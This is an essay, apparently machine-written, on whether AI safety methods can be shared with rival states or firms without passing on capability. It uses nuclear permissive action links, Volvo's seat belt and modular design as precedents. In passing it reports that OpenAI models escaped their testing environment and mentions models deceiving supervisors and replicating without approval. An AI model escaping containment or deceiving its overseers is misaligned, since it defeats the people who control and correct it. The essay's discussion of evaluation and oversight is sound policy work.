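# Can AI safety methods be shared with rivals without sharing capability?

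## The argument for sharing safety features with rivals

States and companies that compete over a dangerous technology have some interest in their competitors' safety. A nuclear weapon that goes off by accident can kill people far from the country that built it, and can start a war that neither side wanted. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that its operators can no longer control may also do damage across borders. The leader in a technology therefore has a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, and leaders have occasionally done so. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union how it locked its nuclear weapons. Often, though, the leader keeps its safety technology to itself, for fear that sharing it would also improve a rival's capabilities.

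Here, the sender is the state or company that shares a safety feature, and the recipient is the one that receives it. A safety feature is any device, method or rule meant to make accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour less likely or less harmful.

The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up to advise on AI and national security, gives a military reason for the United States to care about accidents in its rivals' AI systems. The commissioners thought Russia and China were likely to field AI-enabled weapons after less rigorous testing than American weapons undergo. Such weapons might fail to perform as intended or interact on the battlefield in untested ways, and people or machines might misread each other's signals. AI also speeds up fighting, which leaves less time to calm a crisis.

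Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) make a civilian version of the argument in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They imagine that one state finds a technique that reliably lowers the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. They argue that the state could gain by giving the technique away, provided that doing so lowers the overall risk and reveals nothing commercially or militarily sensitive.

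Governments have been slow to act on the shared interest. Bucknall and colleagues find that the American and Chinese governments cooperate on AI far less than the two countries' universities and companies do. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. The two countries' presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023. In November 2024 they agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that NSCAI had urged the United States to seek three years earlier. Sharing a safety method is harder than making such a pledge because it transfers technology from one side to the other.

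Events of 2026 have made the question more pressing. A presidential memorandum of June 5 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). OpenAI has admitted that two of its models escaped from their testing environment, Sebastian Mallaby says at the start of *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode partly about US-China rivalry.

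### "A Permissive Action Link for AI"

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an authorising code. It is the standard example of safety technology that passed between enemies, and people who hope for something similar in AI sometimes speak of a "Permissive Action Link for AI".

The phrase is reported second-hand as a remark by Jason Matheny, who in 2020 was an NSCAI commissioner and the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its exact wording and setting are uncertain. It probably comes from a 2020 interview on the podcast Eye on AI, which also appeared as a CSET article, *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. The published descriptions of the interview mention a senior official for AI in the national security apparatus, a working group with allies, and AI war games.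 Neither mentions nuclear locks, and both describe cooperation with allies of the United States. It is therefore safer to use the remark as a name for the idea than as evidence of what anyone proposed.

The text of the commission's recommendation the following year is firmer, and its scope is narrower than the phrase suggests. It appears in a chapter on autonomous weapons and does not cover AI systems in general. NSCAI urged the United States to "double down" on features that make such weapons resistant to proliferation, meaning standard ways to stop an unauthorised person from using a weapon or reprogramming it by changing its key parameters. The Departments of Defense and Energy would fund the research. "If appropriate", the United States could share these methods with Russia and China, or potentially other countries, to prevent the spread of certain autonomous weapons or a loss of control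 over them.

The commissioners permitted sharing on a condition that they left vague. They also gave the idea little prominence. The web summary of the chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, includes the call to build the features but omits the clause about sharing them.

A footnote in the draft of January 2021 is more exact. There NSCAI cited the transfer of PAL technology to the Soviet Union as the precedent and then doubted whether AI had any equivalent. An equivalent would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation "without simultaneously significantly increasing the military performance of that system". If somebody did develop one, the commissioners added, the United States would have to consider cooperation case by case. (They dated the PAL transfer to the 1970s, while Bucknall and colleagues put it in the early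 1960s.)

The same reasoning has since been extended from autonomous weapons to AI in general. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the PAL precedent to support the view that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. It warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer must not also advance Chinese AI capabilities, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and cooperate on areas such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. Following that suggestion would rule out a PAL equivalent for AI, at least for now, because a PAL is a technical measure.

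### The three premises

The hope and the warning both rest on the idea that the old transfers were possible because the safety features were separable. A safety feature is separable if the sender can share it without improving the recipient's capability or revealing the sender's core design. If sharing it does either, the feature is entangled. Capability here means what a system can do for its owner, apart from how safely it does it.

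1. A sender will share a safety feature only if it is separable.
2. Seat belts and PALs were separable, and that is why their owners could share them.
3. The methods of AI alignment, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, either are separable or are not.

The implications for AI depend on whether alignment methods can be shared without also sharing capability. If they can't, a sender who behaves as the argument assumes will withhold them, and every developer, including the least skilled and the most hurried, will have to make its systems safe on its own. If they can, the main objection to sharing them no longer applies, and the nuclear precedent is encouraging.

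The definition of "separable" combines two concerns that the literature tends to raise separately. NSCAI's footnote is about whether a shared feature would improve the recipient's weapon. The other concern is whether sharing it would reveal sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States could share early PALs because the devices were simple enough for American experts to explain without compromising sensitive facts about the weapons. A feature might pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a lock that adds nothing to a bomb's yield could still reveal how the bomb is wired.

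The argument is plausible, but one of its weak points is the "only if" in its premise, because rivals have sometimes shared capability itself. American and Russian space agencies built the International Space Station together, and rival powers are working together on ITER, an international project to develop fusion power. Bucknall and colleagues attribute both projects to the wish to pool costs and expertise that no participant could supply alone. Neither project is a safety feature, so neither refutes the premise outright. But they show that a state will accept a gain for its rival when it gets enough in return, and a state might accept one in return for safety as well.

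Companies may also weigh the downsides of sharing differently. Microsoft opened a laboratory in China in 1998 to do ordinary AI research, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. A firm that wants talent and customers in a rival country has reasons to share that a defence ministry lacks. Because "sender" covers actors with quite different thresholds for sharing, a premise that holds for the Pentagon may not hold for a company or a university.

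The historical premise is that seat belts and PALs were separable and that their separability explains why they were shared. Even if both features were perfectly separable, two successes cannot show that separability was the reason. Besides the simplicity of early PALs, Bucknall and colleagues name another condition, that both superpowers saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. To tell the two explanations apart, one would want to know about safety features that leaders shared even though doing so gave something away, and about features they refused to share even though doing so would have given nothing away.

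There is some evidence that cooperation on safety can break down even when it doesn't give away dangerous capability. Ten years ago China and the United States jointly opened a centre of excellence on nuclear security outside Beijing. By July 2026 official engagement between the two governments on nuclear security had broken down, though unofficial meetings of experts continued, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI attributes the breakdown to strategic competition in general and does not mention any leak of weapon designs. RAND also concludes from the PAL case that earlier contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation.

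The recipient also has to be willing to accept the safety method. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a party to joint work might plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in infrastructure that both sides use. A state that accepts a safety device from its main adversary has to consider what else the device might contain. If the argument is right, separating safety from capability removes one large reason for a sender to refuse, but it doesn't create interest or trust.

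The last premise raises a different difficulty, because "alignment methods" covers a varied group of techniques. RAND's caution applies to technical cooperation as a whole. Bucknall and colleagues assess each area separately and conclude that some technical work, on ways to verify claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, may be suitable for cooperation even between rivals. Their approach seems better because, unlike a lock, which is a single object with a single job, the methods developers use to make AI safe act at different stages of a model's life and depend on different kinds of knowledge.

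### The AI methods in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build such models at great expense. Unlike a warhead, which has one use, a single model may write software, answer medical questions and control other programs, so a change to its behaviour in one area can affect many uses at once.

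The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without its maker's permission and train it further, so developers who want to keep control of a model guard its weights closely. A company can share a safety method without sharing weights, for example by describing how it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. How useful the description is without the model depends on the method.

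Developers usually train models in stages. In pretraining, a model acquires most of its general knowledge by learning to predict text, and often other data, from a very large collection. Later training shapes what the model does with that knowledge. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and also to make it better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Much safety work takes place in this later training, alongside work meant only to improve capability.

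Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs to this later stage. It trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and developers adopted it to make models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as their example of a method with a capability externality, a gain in general capability as a side effect of safety work. If they are right, teaching a rival to do RLHF well also helps the rival build a better product, whereas sharing a PAL does not make the rival's bomb more powerful.

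Interpretability methods are used to find out what a model computes internally. A model's owner can inspect its weights, but can learn very little from a list of billions of numbers. Researchers hope that interpretability will let them notice a dangerous tendency before it shows in the model's behaviour, or check whether a model's account of its own reasoning is true. The concern with sharing these methods is that a rival who understands models better may also build better ones.

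Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. A developer might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it tries to deceive the people who supervise it, and use the result to decide whether to release it. Sharing evaluations can be risky, even though they look easy to share because a test changes nothing in the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities can involve information that bears on national security, which a partner in the work might learn. The danger in that case comes more from what the rival could learn from the test questions than from any improvement in its AI.

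## What it means for a safety feature to be separable

A safety feature can convey capability or reveal the sender's design by more than one route. Five questions help to find out whether a particular feature is separable:

1. Performance: does adding the feature change what the system can do?
2. Knowledge: does learning how the feature works help the recipient build a stronger system?
3. Exposure: does sharing it reveal the sender's design or weak points?
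4. Transfer: can the sender convey it without close contact between the two sides' engineers?
5. Removal: does the system still work when someone takes the feature off?

For a fully separable feature the answers are no, no, no, yes and yes.

### The tests in everyday cases

A smoke alarm in a bakery doesn't affect the bread. An oven thermostat prevents fires by stopping the oven from overheating, but it also improves the bread, so a baker who gives one to a competitor improves the competitor's product. The thermostat fails the performance test, which rules out only features that improve performance. A speed limiter makes a lorry slower, so a rival haulage firm that fits one gains no capability, though it may refuse the limiter for that reason. In AI, the loss of performance or extra cost of making a model safer is called the alignment tax.

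Suppose a bicycle maker has a test that shows where frames crack. Running the test doesn't change how a bicycle performs, so the test is separable in terms of performance. But it is not separable in terms of knowledge, because a rival who learns where frames crack also learns where they don't, and can use less metal there to build a lighter bicycle. Bucknall and colleagues worry that an AI rival might similarly repurpose a safety advance to make its systems more fit for use. One of their examples is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification and could uncover properties of the system unknown to its developers. They also distinguish between improving on the most advanced systems in the world and helping a rival catch up with the leader. This distinction matters to the bicycle maker, who gives away very little if the rival already builds the lighter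 frame.

Exposure is the risk that sharing reveals the sender's own weaknesses. A family that shows a neighbour the plan of its burglar alarm reveals which window has no sensor, even though the plan does not make the neighbour stronger in general. The sensitive information may also lie outside the technology under discussion. Bucknall and colleagues point out that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what AI-enabled cyberattacks could do to it, and a foreign partner in the project would gain that knowledge too.

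A small leak can do great damage. Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations at random will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and will need only about 500. A sender that judged its exposure by the number of pages it shared would miss a small detail that, like the click, greatly shortens the search.

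Under the transfer test, a swimming pool's depth markings are separable because anyone can copy them from a photograph. A lifeguard's skill is not, because a new lifeguard needs to spend time beside an experienced one to learn to spot a swimmer in trouble. Under the removal test, the guard on a circular saw is separable because the saw still cuts after the guard is unscrewed. The rounded tips of children's scissors are not, because removing the roundness means regrinding the blades.

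The performance, knowledge and exposure tests follow directly from the definition, so a feature that clearly fails any one of them is entangled. Failing the transfer or removal test is better treated as a warning sign. If a feature takes months of joint work to convey, the recipient's engineers have months to learn other things. If it can be removed cleanly, it probably has few connections to the rest of the system, so the sender can explain it without explaining everything else. Rounded scissors are one exception, because they fail the removal test but nobody learns to make a sharper blade by copying them. A feature that is easy to remove also has a drawback for safety, because the recipient can disable it.

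Whether a safety feature is separable can depend on what the sender hands over. The bicycle maker could give its rival the crack test itself, or it could test the rival's frames and report only whether each one passed. The rival would learn much less from the second option. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what its members could learn about one another. It let them fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on beforehand.

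### Knowledge that documents do not carry

The lifeguard's skill is an example of tacit knowledge, which passes between people who work together. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh. They define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people can't transfer it effectively by impersonal means alone.

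MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and weapon designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and making them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

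The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, supports their view. As the two researchers recalled in The Independent, its physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

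The Nth Country Experiment is some evidence on the other side. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons, and asked whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified material alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how they designed a bomb. So a capable reader can get a long way with documents. But the physicists only had to design a weapon, not build one as Los Alamos did.

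Tacit knowledge can both help and hinder a sender that wants to share a safety method without sharing capability. A written account of the method may leak less capability than the sender fears, because readers lack the know-how to exploit it. But they may also lack the know-how to make the method work. The obvious remedy is to send engineers along with the document, but engineers who work together tend to discuss more than the agreed subject. A method that depends heavily on tacit knowledge is therefore hard to share safely, even if nothing in the method is secret.

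### Where to draw the boundaries

Simon's safe comes from his larger 1962 argument about how complex systems divide into parts. He asked readers to picture a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

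Simon called a system of this kind nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, not the details of each cubicle. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. This rate is zero if the two share no wall, large if they are neighbours in the same room, and small if a room wall divides them. The building is nearly decomposable if no rate between rooms exceeds some small number ε. As Simon noted, how many systems meet this standard depends on how small ε must be.

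Separability is likewise a matter of degree. The more leakage a sender tolerates, the more it can share, and a sender that tolerates none will find almost nothing to share. For AI models, researchers have tried to measure statistically how strongly safety and capability are linked. As with the building, a feature that seems independent when the sender hands it over may later affect the rest of the recipient's system, as engineers adapt other parts to it.

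Economists of design took up the same idea and called it modularity. In Baldwin and Clark's *Design Rules, Volume 1*, a modular system consists of parts that people can design independently but that work together as a whole. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, an example from that book, distinguishes hidden modules, whose design decisions do not affect other modules, from visible modules, which embody the design rules that everyone else must follow for the parts to fit together. A safety feature in a hidden module should be easier to share, since sharing a visible module would reveal something about how the rest of the system is organised.

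Engineers usually choose module boundaries for technical reasons, so a module may contain both what the owner could share and what it wants to keep. In *IP Modularity*, Henkel, Baldwin and Shih (2012) propose choosing the boundaries with intellectual property (IP) in mind. They call a system IP-modular if no module mixes kinds of knowledge that the owner must treat differently.

One of their cases is M-Systems, a maker of flash memory. In 2005 its customers increasingly wanted it to publish its driver, the software that lets a device operate the memory, as open source code. The driver contained code that M-Systems wanted to keep secret, so the company put that code on the memory device itself and published the thin remainder. The published part gave customers what they needed and could pass the knowledge and exposure tests, which the original driver would have failed.

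In another of their cases, a carmaker developed a stability control system that relied heavily on the antilock brakes it bought from a supplier. A single integrated unit would have been the best technical solution. But the supplier also sold brakes to other carmakers, and the stability system was a selling point that the carmaker did not want them to have. The carmaker therefore built the system as a separate module and added it to the brakes during assembly. It made the safety feature separable in order to withhold it. This is a reason to doubt that separability will lead to sharing. Buyers pay for safety, so a company can lose sales by sharing a safety feature even when it shares nothing else.

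A sender can apply the same approach to people. In the 1960s Michelin divided the manufacture of its steel-belted radial tyres into two processes and did not rotate employees between them, so only a handful of senior managers understood the whole process. A sender worried about tacit knowledge could choose engineers who know the safety feature well but little else.

Companies can often rely on patents and contracts as well as secrecy, but no court could reliably enforce a licence between rival states. A state that shares part of a system with an adversary therefore has to depend on hiding the rest. *The Impact of Modularity on Intellectual Property and Value Appropriation* describes a comparable situation in business, where a firm can use modularity to hide information when legal rights are ineffective or costly to enforce.

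To separate the parts, M-Systems had to rewrite its software, redesign its memory device and change its production. For both the driver and the stability system, Henkel and colleagues think one integrated module would probably have been technically better. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) describes the same trade-off in the product design literature, which favours modular designs when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. Separating the parts later is typically difficult and expensive, so Henkel and colleagues suggest that a firm facing an uncertain future may want to make its design more modular than it currently needs.

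Separability is partly a design choice, because the owner of an entangled safety feature can sometimes pay for a redesign that separates it. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Engineers can put a filter outside a model, but the weights come from training, and nobody designed boundaries inside them.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse with separability

Whether a safety feature is separable depends on what else the recipient gets with it. This is different from whether it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A smoke alarm is dual-use, because it works as well in a barracks as in a nursery, but it is still separable.

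The history of a jet engine shows how an owner can share a dual-use technology and keep its secrets. General Electric (GE) developed the F101 engine for the American B-1 bomber, then wanted to build an airliner engine from it with the French company SNECMA. The most secret part was the hot section, where the fuel burns. Turbine blades there often run hotter than the melting point of their alloys, and survive because of proprietary cooling techniques and ceramic coatings. The State Department's munitions office recommended refusing an export licence. Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed the dispute at a meeting in 1973 and agreed that GE would build the hot section in the United States and export it to France, where the low-pressure section would be added. The technology was as useful for bombers as before, but GE kept the knowledge of how to make it. France was an ally, however, and a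 rival might have taken the hot section apart.

Separability is also different from low cost. The concrete building around a nuclear reactor is very expensive but adds nothing to the reactor's output. A one-sentence explanation of why a prototype failed costs nothing to share but might save a competitor a year.

Modularity comes closest to separability, but it corresponds mainly to the removal test. The cartridge is the easiest part of an inkjet printer to remove, but it is also one of the parts that HP and Canon least want others to make. They put the printhead in the cartridge, even though printheads outlast the ink and leaving them in the printer would have been cheaper. Henkel and colleagues explain that a plain ink tank would have been easy to imitate, while patents protected the printhead well.

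### A rule for deciding whether to share

A sender still has to weigh what it gives away against what it gains. Let *u* be the number of times the recipient uses its system over some period, *p* the chance of an accident per use, and *H* the harm that one accident does to the sender. Then *u* × *p* is the expected number of accidents, and *u* × *p* × *H* is the harm the sender can expect from them. The sender should share a safety feature if

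fall in (*u* × *p* × *H*) > cost of the recipient's added capability + cost of exposure

with everything measured in the same units.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that *H* is 1,000, *u* is 10, and the feature lowers *p* from 0.010 to 0.004. The sender's expected harm falls from 100 to 40, a gain of 60. The sender should share the feature if it is separable and the two losses total 5, but keep it if it is entangled and they total 75. If the entangled feature instead lowered *p* to 0.001, the gain would be 90, and the sender should share it even with losses of 75.

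| Feature (invented numbers) | *p* after sharing | Gain | Cost | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 0.004 | 60 | 5 | Yes |
| Entangled | 0.004 | 60 | 75 | No |
| Entangled, more effective | 0.001 | 90 | 75 | Yes |

The entangled feature breaks even when it lowers *p* to 0.0025. Separability is therefore one factor in deciding whether to share a feature. It limits how much capability a rival gains, but a large enough gain in safety can justify sharing a feature that transfers more.

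A separable feature can also fail the rule. If an accident would mostly hurt the recipient's own citizens, *H* might be only 50. Lowering *p* to 0.004 would then gain the sender only 3, and a self-interested sender would not accept a loss of even 5 in exchange. Two officials could agree on how separable a method is but disagree about sharing it, because one expects an accident abroad to do much more damage at home.

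The rule holds *u* fixed, although people may use a safer system more. It omits the sales that the carmaker would have lost by sharing its stability control. It also assumes that the recipient will install the feature and keep it. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected gain from the more effective entangled feature drops from 90 to 45. But the cost may stay at 75, since a recipient can learn from a safety feature without using it.

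## Seat belts and nuclear weapon locks

The argument's historical premise is that seat belts and nuclear weapon locks (PALs) could be shared because they were separable. The seat belt is easy to examine because Volvo's patent on the design is public. Nuclear locks are harder to examine because governments keep most of the details secret. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) uses interviews and archives to explain why the United States gave nuclear safety technology to some countries and withheld it from others. It concludes that complex devices can pass between states only if the scientists on both sides have worked together enough to trust each other.

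### Volvo's three-point belt

Gustave-Désiré Leveau patented a four-point safety belt in France in 1903, more than fifty years before Volvo's, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a short history by the German patent office (DPMA). By the late 1950s there were simple lap belts and six-point racing harnesses, but no design had become standard in ordinary cars. Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, to develop a belt for ordinary cars. He applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958, and Volvo began fitting the belt as standard the following year.

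Bohlin ran one strap across the hips and another diagonally across the chest. The straps meet at a low anchor beside the seat, so they form a V pointing at the floor, and the belt stays in place under load. Griswold's earlier three-point belt formed a Y. Volvo Cars describes Bohlin's invention as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation". *On July 10, 1962, U.S. Patent No. 3,043,625 issued to Nils Bohlin*, by the patent lawyers at Harness IP, instead credits him with a novel design that fixed all three anchor points to the vehicle and none to the seat.

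On either account, a rival who studied Volvo's three-point belt would learn where to attach the straps but almost nothing about Volvo's engines, gearboxes or steering. The belt is about as separable from the rest of the car as a safety feature can be. It doesn't make the car faster, any competent engineer could copy it from a drawing, and the car still drives without it.

The seat belt is still weak evidence for the premise, which is about senders who fear that sharing will reveal something. Volvo had no secret to protect. An inventor who patents something publishes how it works, and in return can stop others from using it for some years. Volvo's rivals could already read the patent, or buy a Volvo and look. When Volvo let them use the design, it gave up a legal right but revealed nothing new.

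Separability also doesn't explain why Volvo gave up that right. The company let all carmakers use the patent for free, according to Volvo Cars' *Volvo celebrates 70 years of the seatbelt saving lives*. It could have charged for licences, as owners of separable inventions often do, or kept the belt to itself as a selling point. The carmaker that built its stability control as a separate module did so to keep it from competitors. Most accounts of Volvo's generosity come from Volvo, which has made it part of its brand. For the belt's sixtieth anniversary, Volvo Cars opened a digital library of its safety research and urged the rest of the industry to use it.

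The seat belt also differs from a nuclear lock in whom it protects. A belt mostly protects its wearer, while a nuclear accident abroad can harm the sender's own citizens. A driver's death in another company's car did Volvo no harm, so *H* in the rule for sharing was close to zero. If Volvo had followed the rule strictly, it would have kept the patent closed. The belt is a good example of how easily a separable feature can spread, though West Germany did not require belts in new cars until 1974. It is little evidence of what a state with secrets would do.

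### Safety features tied into the whole car

Automatic emergency braking is much harder to separate from the rest of the car. The system has to detect a car or pedestrian ahead, estimate how fast the gap is closing, predict whether the driver will react in time, and apply the brakes if not. It therefore uses the car's sensors, software and brakes, and engineers have to tune it to the car's weight and stopping distance.

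A carmaker that taught a rival to build good automatic braking would also teach it how to make a car perceive the road. The same skill is useful for automated driving and for cruise control that keeps its distance from traffic, which both help sell cars. Teaching it would also reveal how the carmaker's own cars perceive the road and where they do so poorly. Automatic braking therefore fails the performance, knowledge and exposure tests. It probably fails the transfer test too, because the rival's engineers would need help adapting it to their own vehicles.

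The belt itself has been moving in this direction. Volvo Cars (2025) announced a "multi-adaptive" belt for the electric EX60, which uses data from sensors inside and outside the car. In a crash, the belt first tightens to hold the occupant and then gives way slightly to limit the force on the chest. According to Volvo Cars' *Volvo Safe Space Technology*, the sensors can detect the speed and size of surrounding vehicles and the occupant's posture, among other things. The belt has 11 settings for limiting the force, up from three in earlier advanced belts, and Volvo can update it remotely.

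A competitor can still copy Bohlin's V-shaped belt from a photograph, but not the 11 settings, which depend on crash data, software and sensors that the car also uses for other purposes. The seat belt has the same purpose as in 1959 but is now harder to separate from the rest of the car. Nuclear locks changed in a similar way, so it matters a great deal which generation of PAL the precedent refers to.

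### The first nuclear locks

The United States developed PALs out of concern about its own weapons. It had placed nuclear weapons in European NATO countries, and after reading a congressional committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending more while officials studied how to control them. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, began a crash programme to build a coded lock. It was first called a "Prescribed Action Link", but officials changed "Prescribed" to "Permissive", which sounded less restrictive, in the hope of appeasing the military.

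The armed forces had long resisted locks because they feared losing some of their independence and feared that a faulty lock might disable a warhead in a crisis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. AI developers make a similar complaint about an alignment tax. A lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield or a missile's range, although it may encourage a government to station its weapons in more places.

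An early permissive action link (PAL) was an electro-mechanical switch that took a four-digit code. The people guarding the weapon did not need to hold the code, because a higher authority could send it with the order to use the weapon. A thief who took the weapon, or an officer who decided to act without orders, would therefore lack the code needed to use it. The lock supplemented the existing rules about who could order a nuclear strike.

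The United States shared the idea in roughly this much detail. Between 1961 and 1963, information about the locks reached the Soviet Union by three public or semi-public routes: a press article, a speech, and a Pugwash meeting. John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department official, gave the speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear dangers. These dates agree with those of Bucknall and colleagues and suggest that NSCAI's date for the transfer, the 1970s, is too late.

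The phrase "transfer of PAL technology" overstates what happened. The Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, so it could certainly build a coded switch. It stood to learn that the United States considered such a switch worth having and had found a workable way to use one. This was explicit knowledge that could be conveyed in a speech, so nobody had to send locks or blueprints to Moscow, and no American engineer had to look inside a Soviet weapon.

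By announcing that it was putting locks on its weapons, the United States also admitted that it had worried about who could use them, but this admission was of little use to a weapon designer. The concept of the early PAL easily passes the performance, knowledge and transfer tests and nearly passes the exposure test, so the separability part of the premise holds up well here.

There is stronger evidence that the United States disclosed the information than that the Soviet Union acted on it. Soviet controls over nuclear weapons were secret, and outsiders have reconstructed them largely from later recollections. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to keep tight control of weapons in the field, so even proof that they adopted coded locks would not show that the American disclosures prompted them to.

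This gap does little to weaken the premise, which concerns the sender's willingness to share, but it is a bigger problem for the hope that people base on the precedent. If Soviet engineers would have built locks anyway, or if McNaughton's remarks did not lead them to build any, the United States took a small risk for a small benefit.

### Safety devices inside the weapon

Ding distinguishes nuclear safety technologies, which reduce the risk of accidental detonation, from nuclear security technologies, which reduce the risk of unauthorised use. PALs are security devices. An environmental sensing device (ESD) is a safety device that detects whether a weapon is following its normal trajectory or an abnormal one, such as a fall from a loading truck.

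The first PALs were almost accessories. Engineers built later generations into the weapon itself, which made them harder for an intruder to defeat. An ESD is always specific to its weapon, because it has to recognise the conditions of a normal flight, which depend on the weapon and how its owner delivers it. Explaining exactly what an ESD checks for therefore partly explains how the weapon reaches its target.

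American officials had two reasons to worry about revealing how their locks worked. A recipient that learned how a lock fitted into an American warhead would also learn something about the warhead. And because the United States relied on similar locks, a detailed account of one might help an adversary look for weaknesses in the others. Both dangers would exist even if the lock did nothing to make the recipient's bombs more powerful, so a modern PAL could meet NSCAI's condition about military performance and still be too sensitive to share.

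So far, the features with few connections to the rest of the system have been easy to share. Insensitive high explosive is an exception. The conventional explosive in a nuclear warhead starts the process that leads to the nuclear explosion, and the insensitive kind is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. It needs no codes or sensors, so it has fewer links to other parts than a PAL. But the conventional explosive is part of the warhead's core design, and a state that changes it has to rework that design. Anyone who gave detailed help with the change would be helping to design a nuclear warhead.

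Complexity and entanglement are therefore different. A complex device usually has many connections through which information can leak, but a simple device can also be entangled, because it may sit in the place the sender most wants to hide. How much is revealed also depends on what the sender shares. Saying publicly that insensitive explosives exist and make accidents less likely reveals about as much as McNaughton's speech did, but helping another state put them into a warhead would reveal more.

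### Ding's four cases

The United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Russia, but withheld important techniques from China and Pakistan. This puzzled some of the people involved. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said of PALs, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this", and named India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples.

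Scholars had mostly attributed the refusals to the sender's motives. Helping a new nuclear state guard its weapons might look like approval of its arsenal, which could encourage other states to build their own, and the help might also be politically damaging. Ding thinks motives are only part of the explanation, because a state that wants to help may be unable to do so safely. He tests this idea on four U.S. decisions.

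His theory combines two factors, the complexity of the technology and the strength of the technical cooperation between the two countries. A country can share a basic device by explaining the idea, but a complex one involves tacit knowledge, so the scientists have to meet, and each meeting risks revealing something sensitive. Scientists who have worked together for a long time trust each other more and know better which subjects to avoid, so they can pass on the know-how while keeping the secrets. The four cases fit the theory as follows.

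| | Weak technical cooperation | Robust technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic technology | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: shared | (no case) |
| Complex technology | China, 1990–1999: withheld; Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

The comparison between the Soviet Union and China is the most favourable to the premise. US relations with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s were at least as hostile as US relations with China in the 1990s, yet the United States shared the simpler technology with the Soviet Union and withheld the more complex one from China. The comparison between China and Russia is the least favourable, because the technology was complex in both cases but only Russia received help.

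Americans disagreed about whether they would have to know the design of Pakistan's warheads to fit locks to them. If the lock had to suit a particular warhead, Pakistan would have needed to reveal its design and the Americans would have needed to work with it. If a more general lock would do, Pakistan could have installed it without showing anyone the inside of the weapon. The term "PAL" covers several generations of device, and a lock that resembled the first PALs would have been easier to supply at a distance but would probably have given less protection.

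Much of the exposure in this case would have fallen on the recipient, although the premise describes exposure as the sender's problem. Accepting a safety feature can be dangerous for the recipient even if giving it is harmless for the sender.

### Sharing through contact

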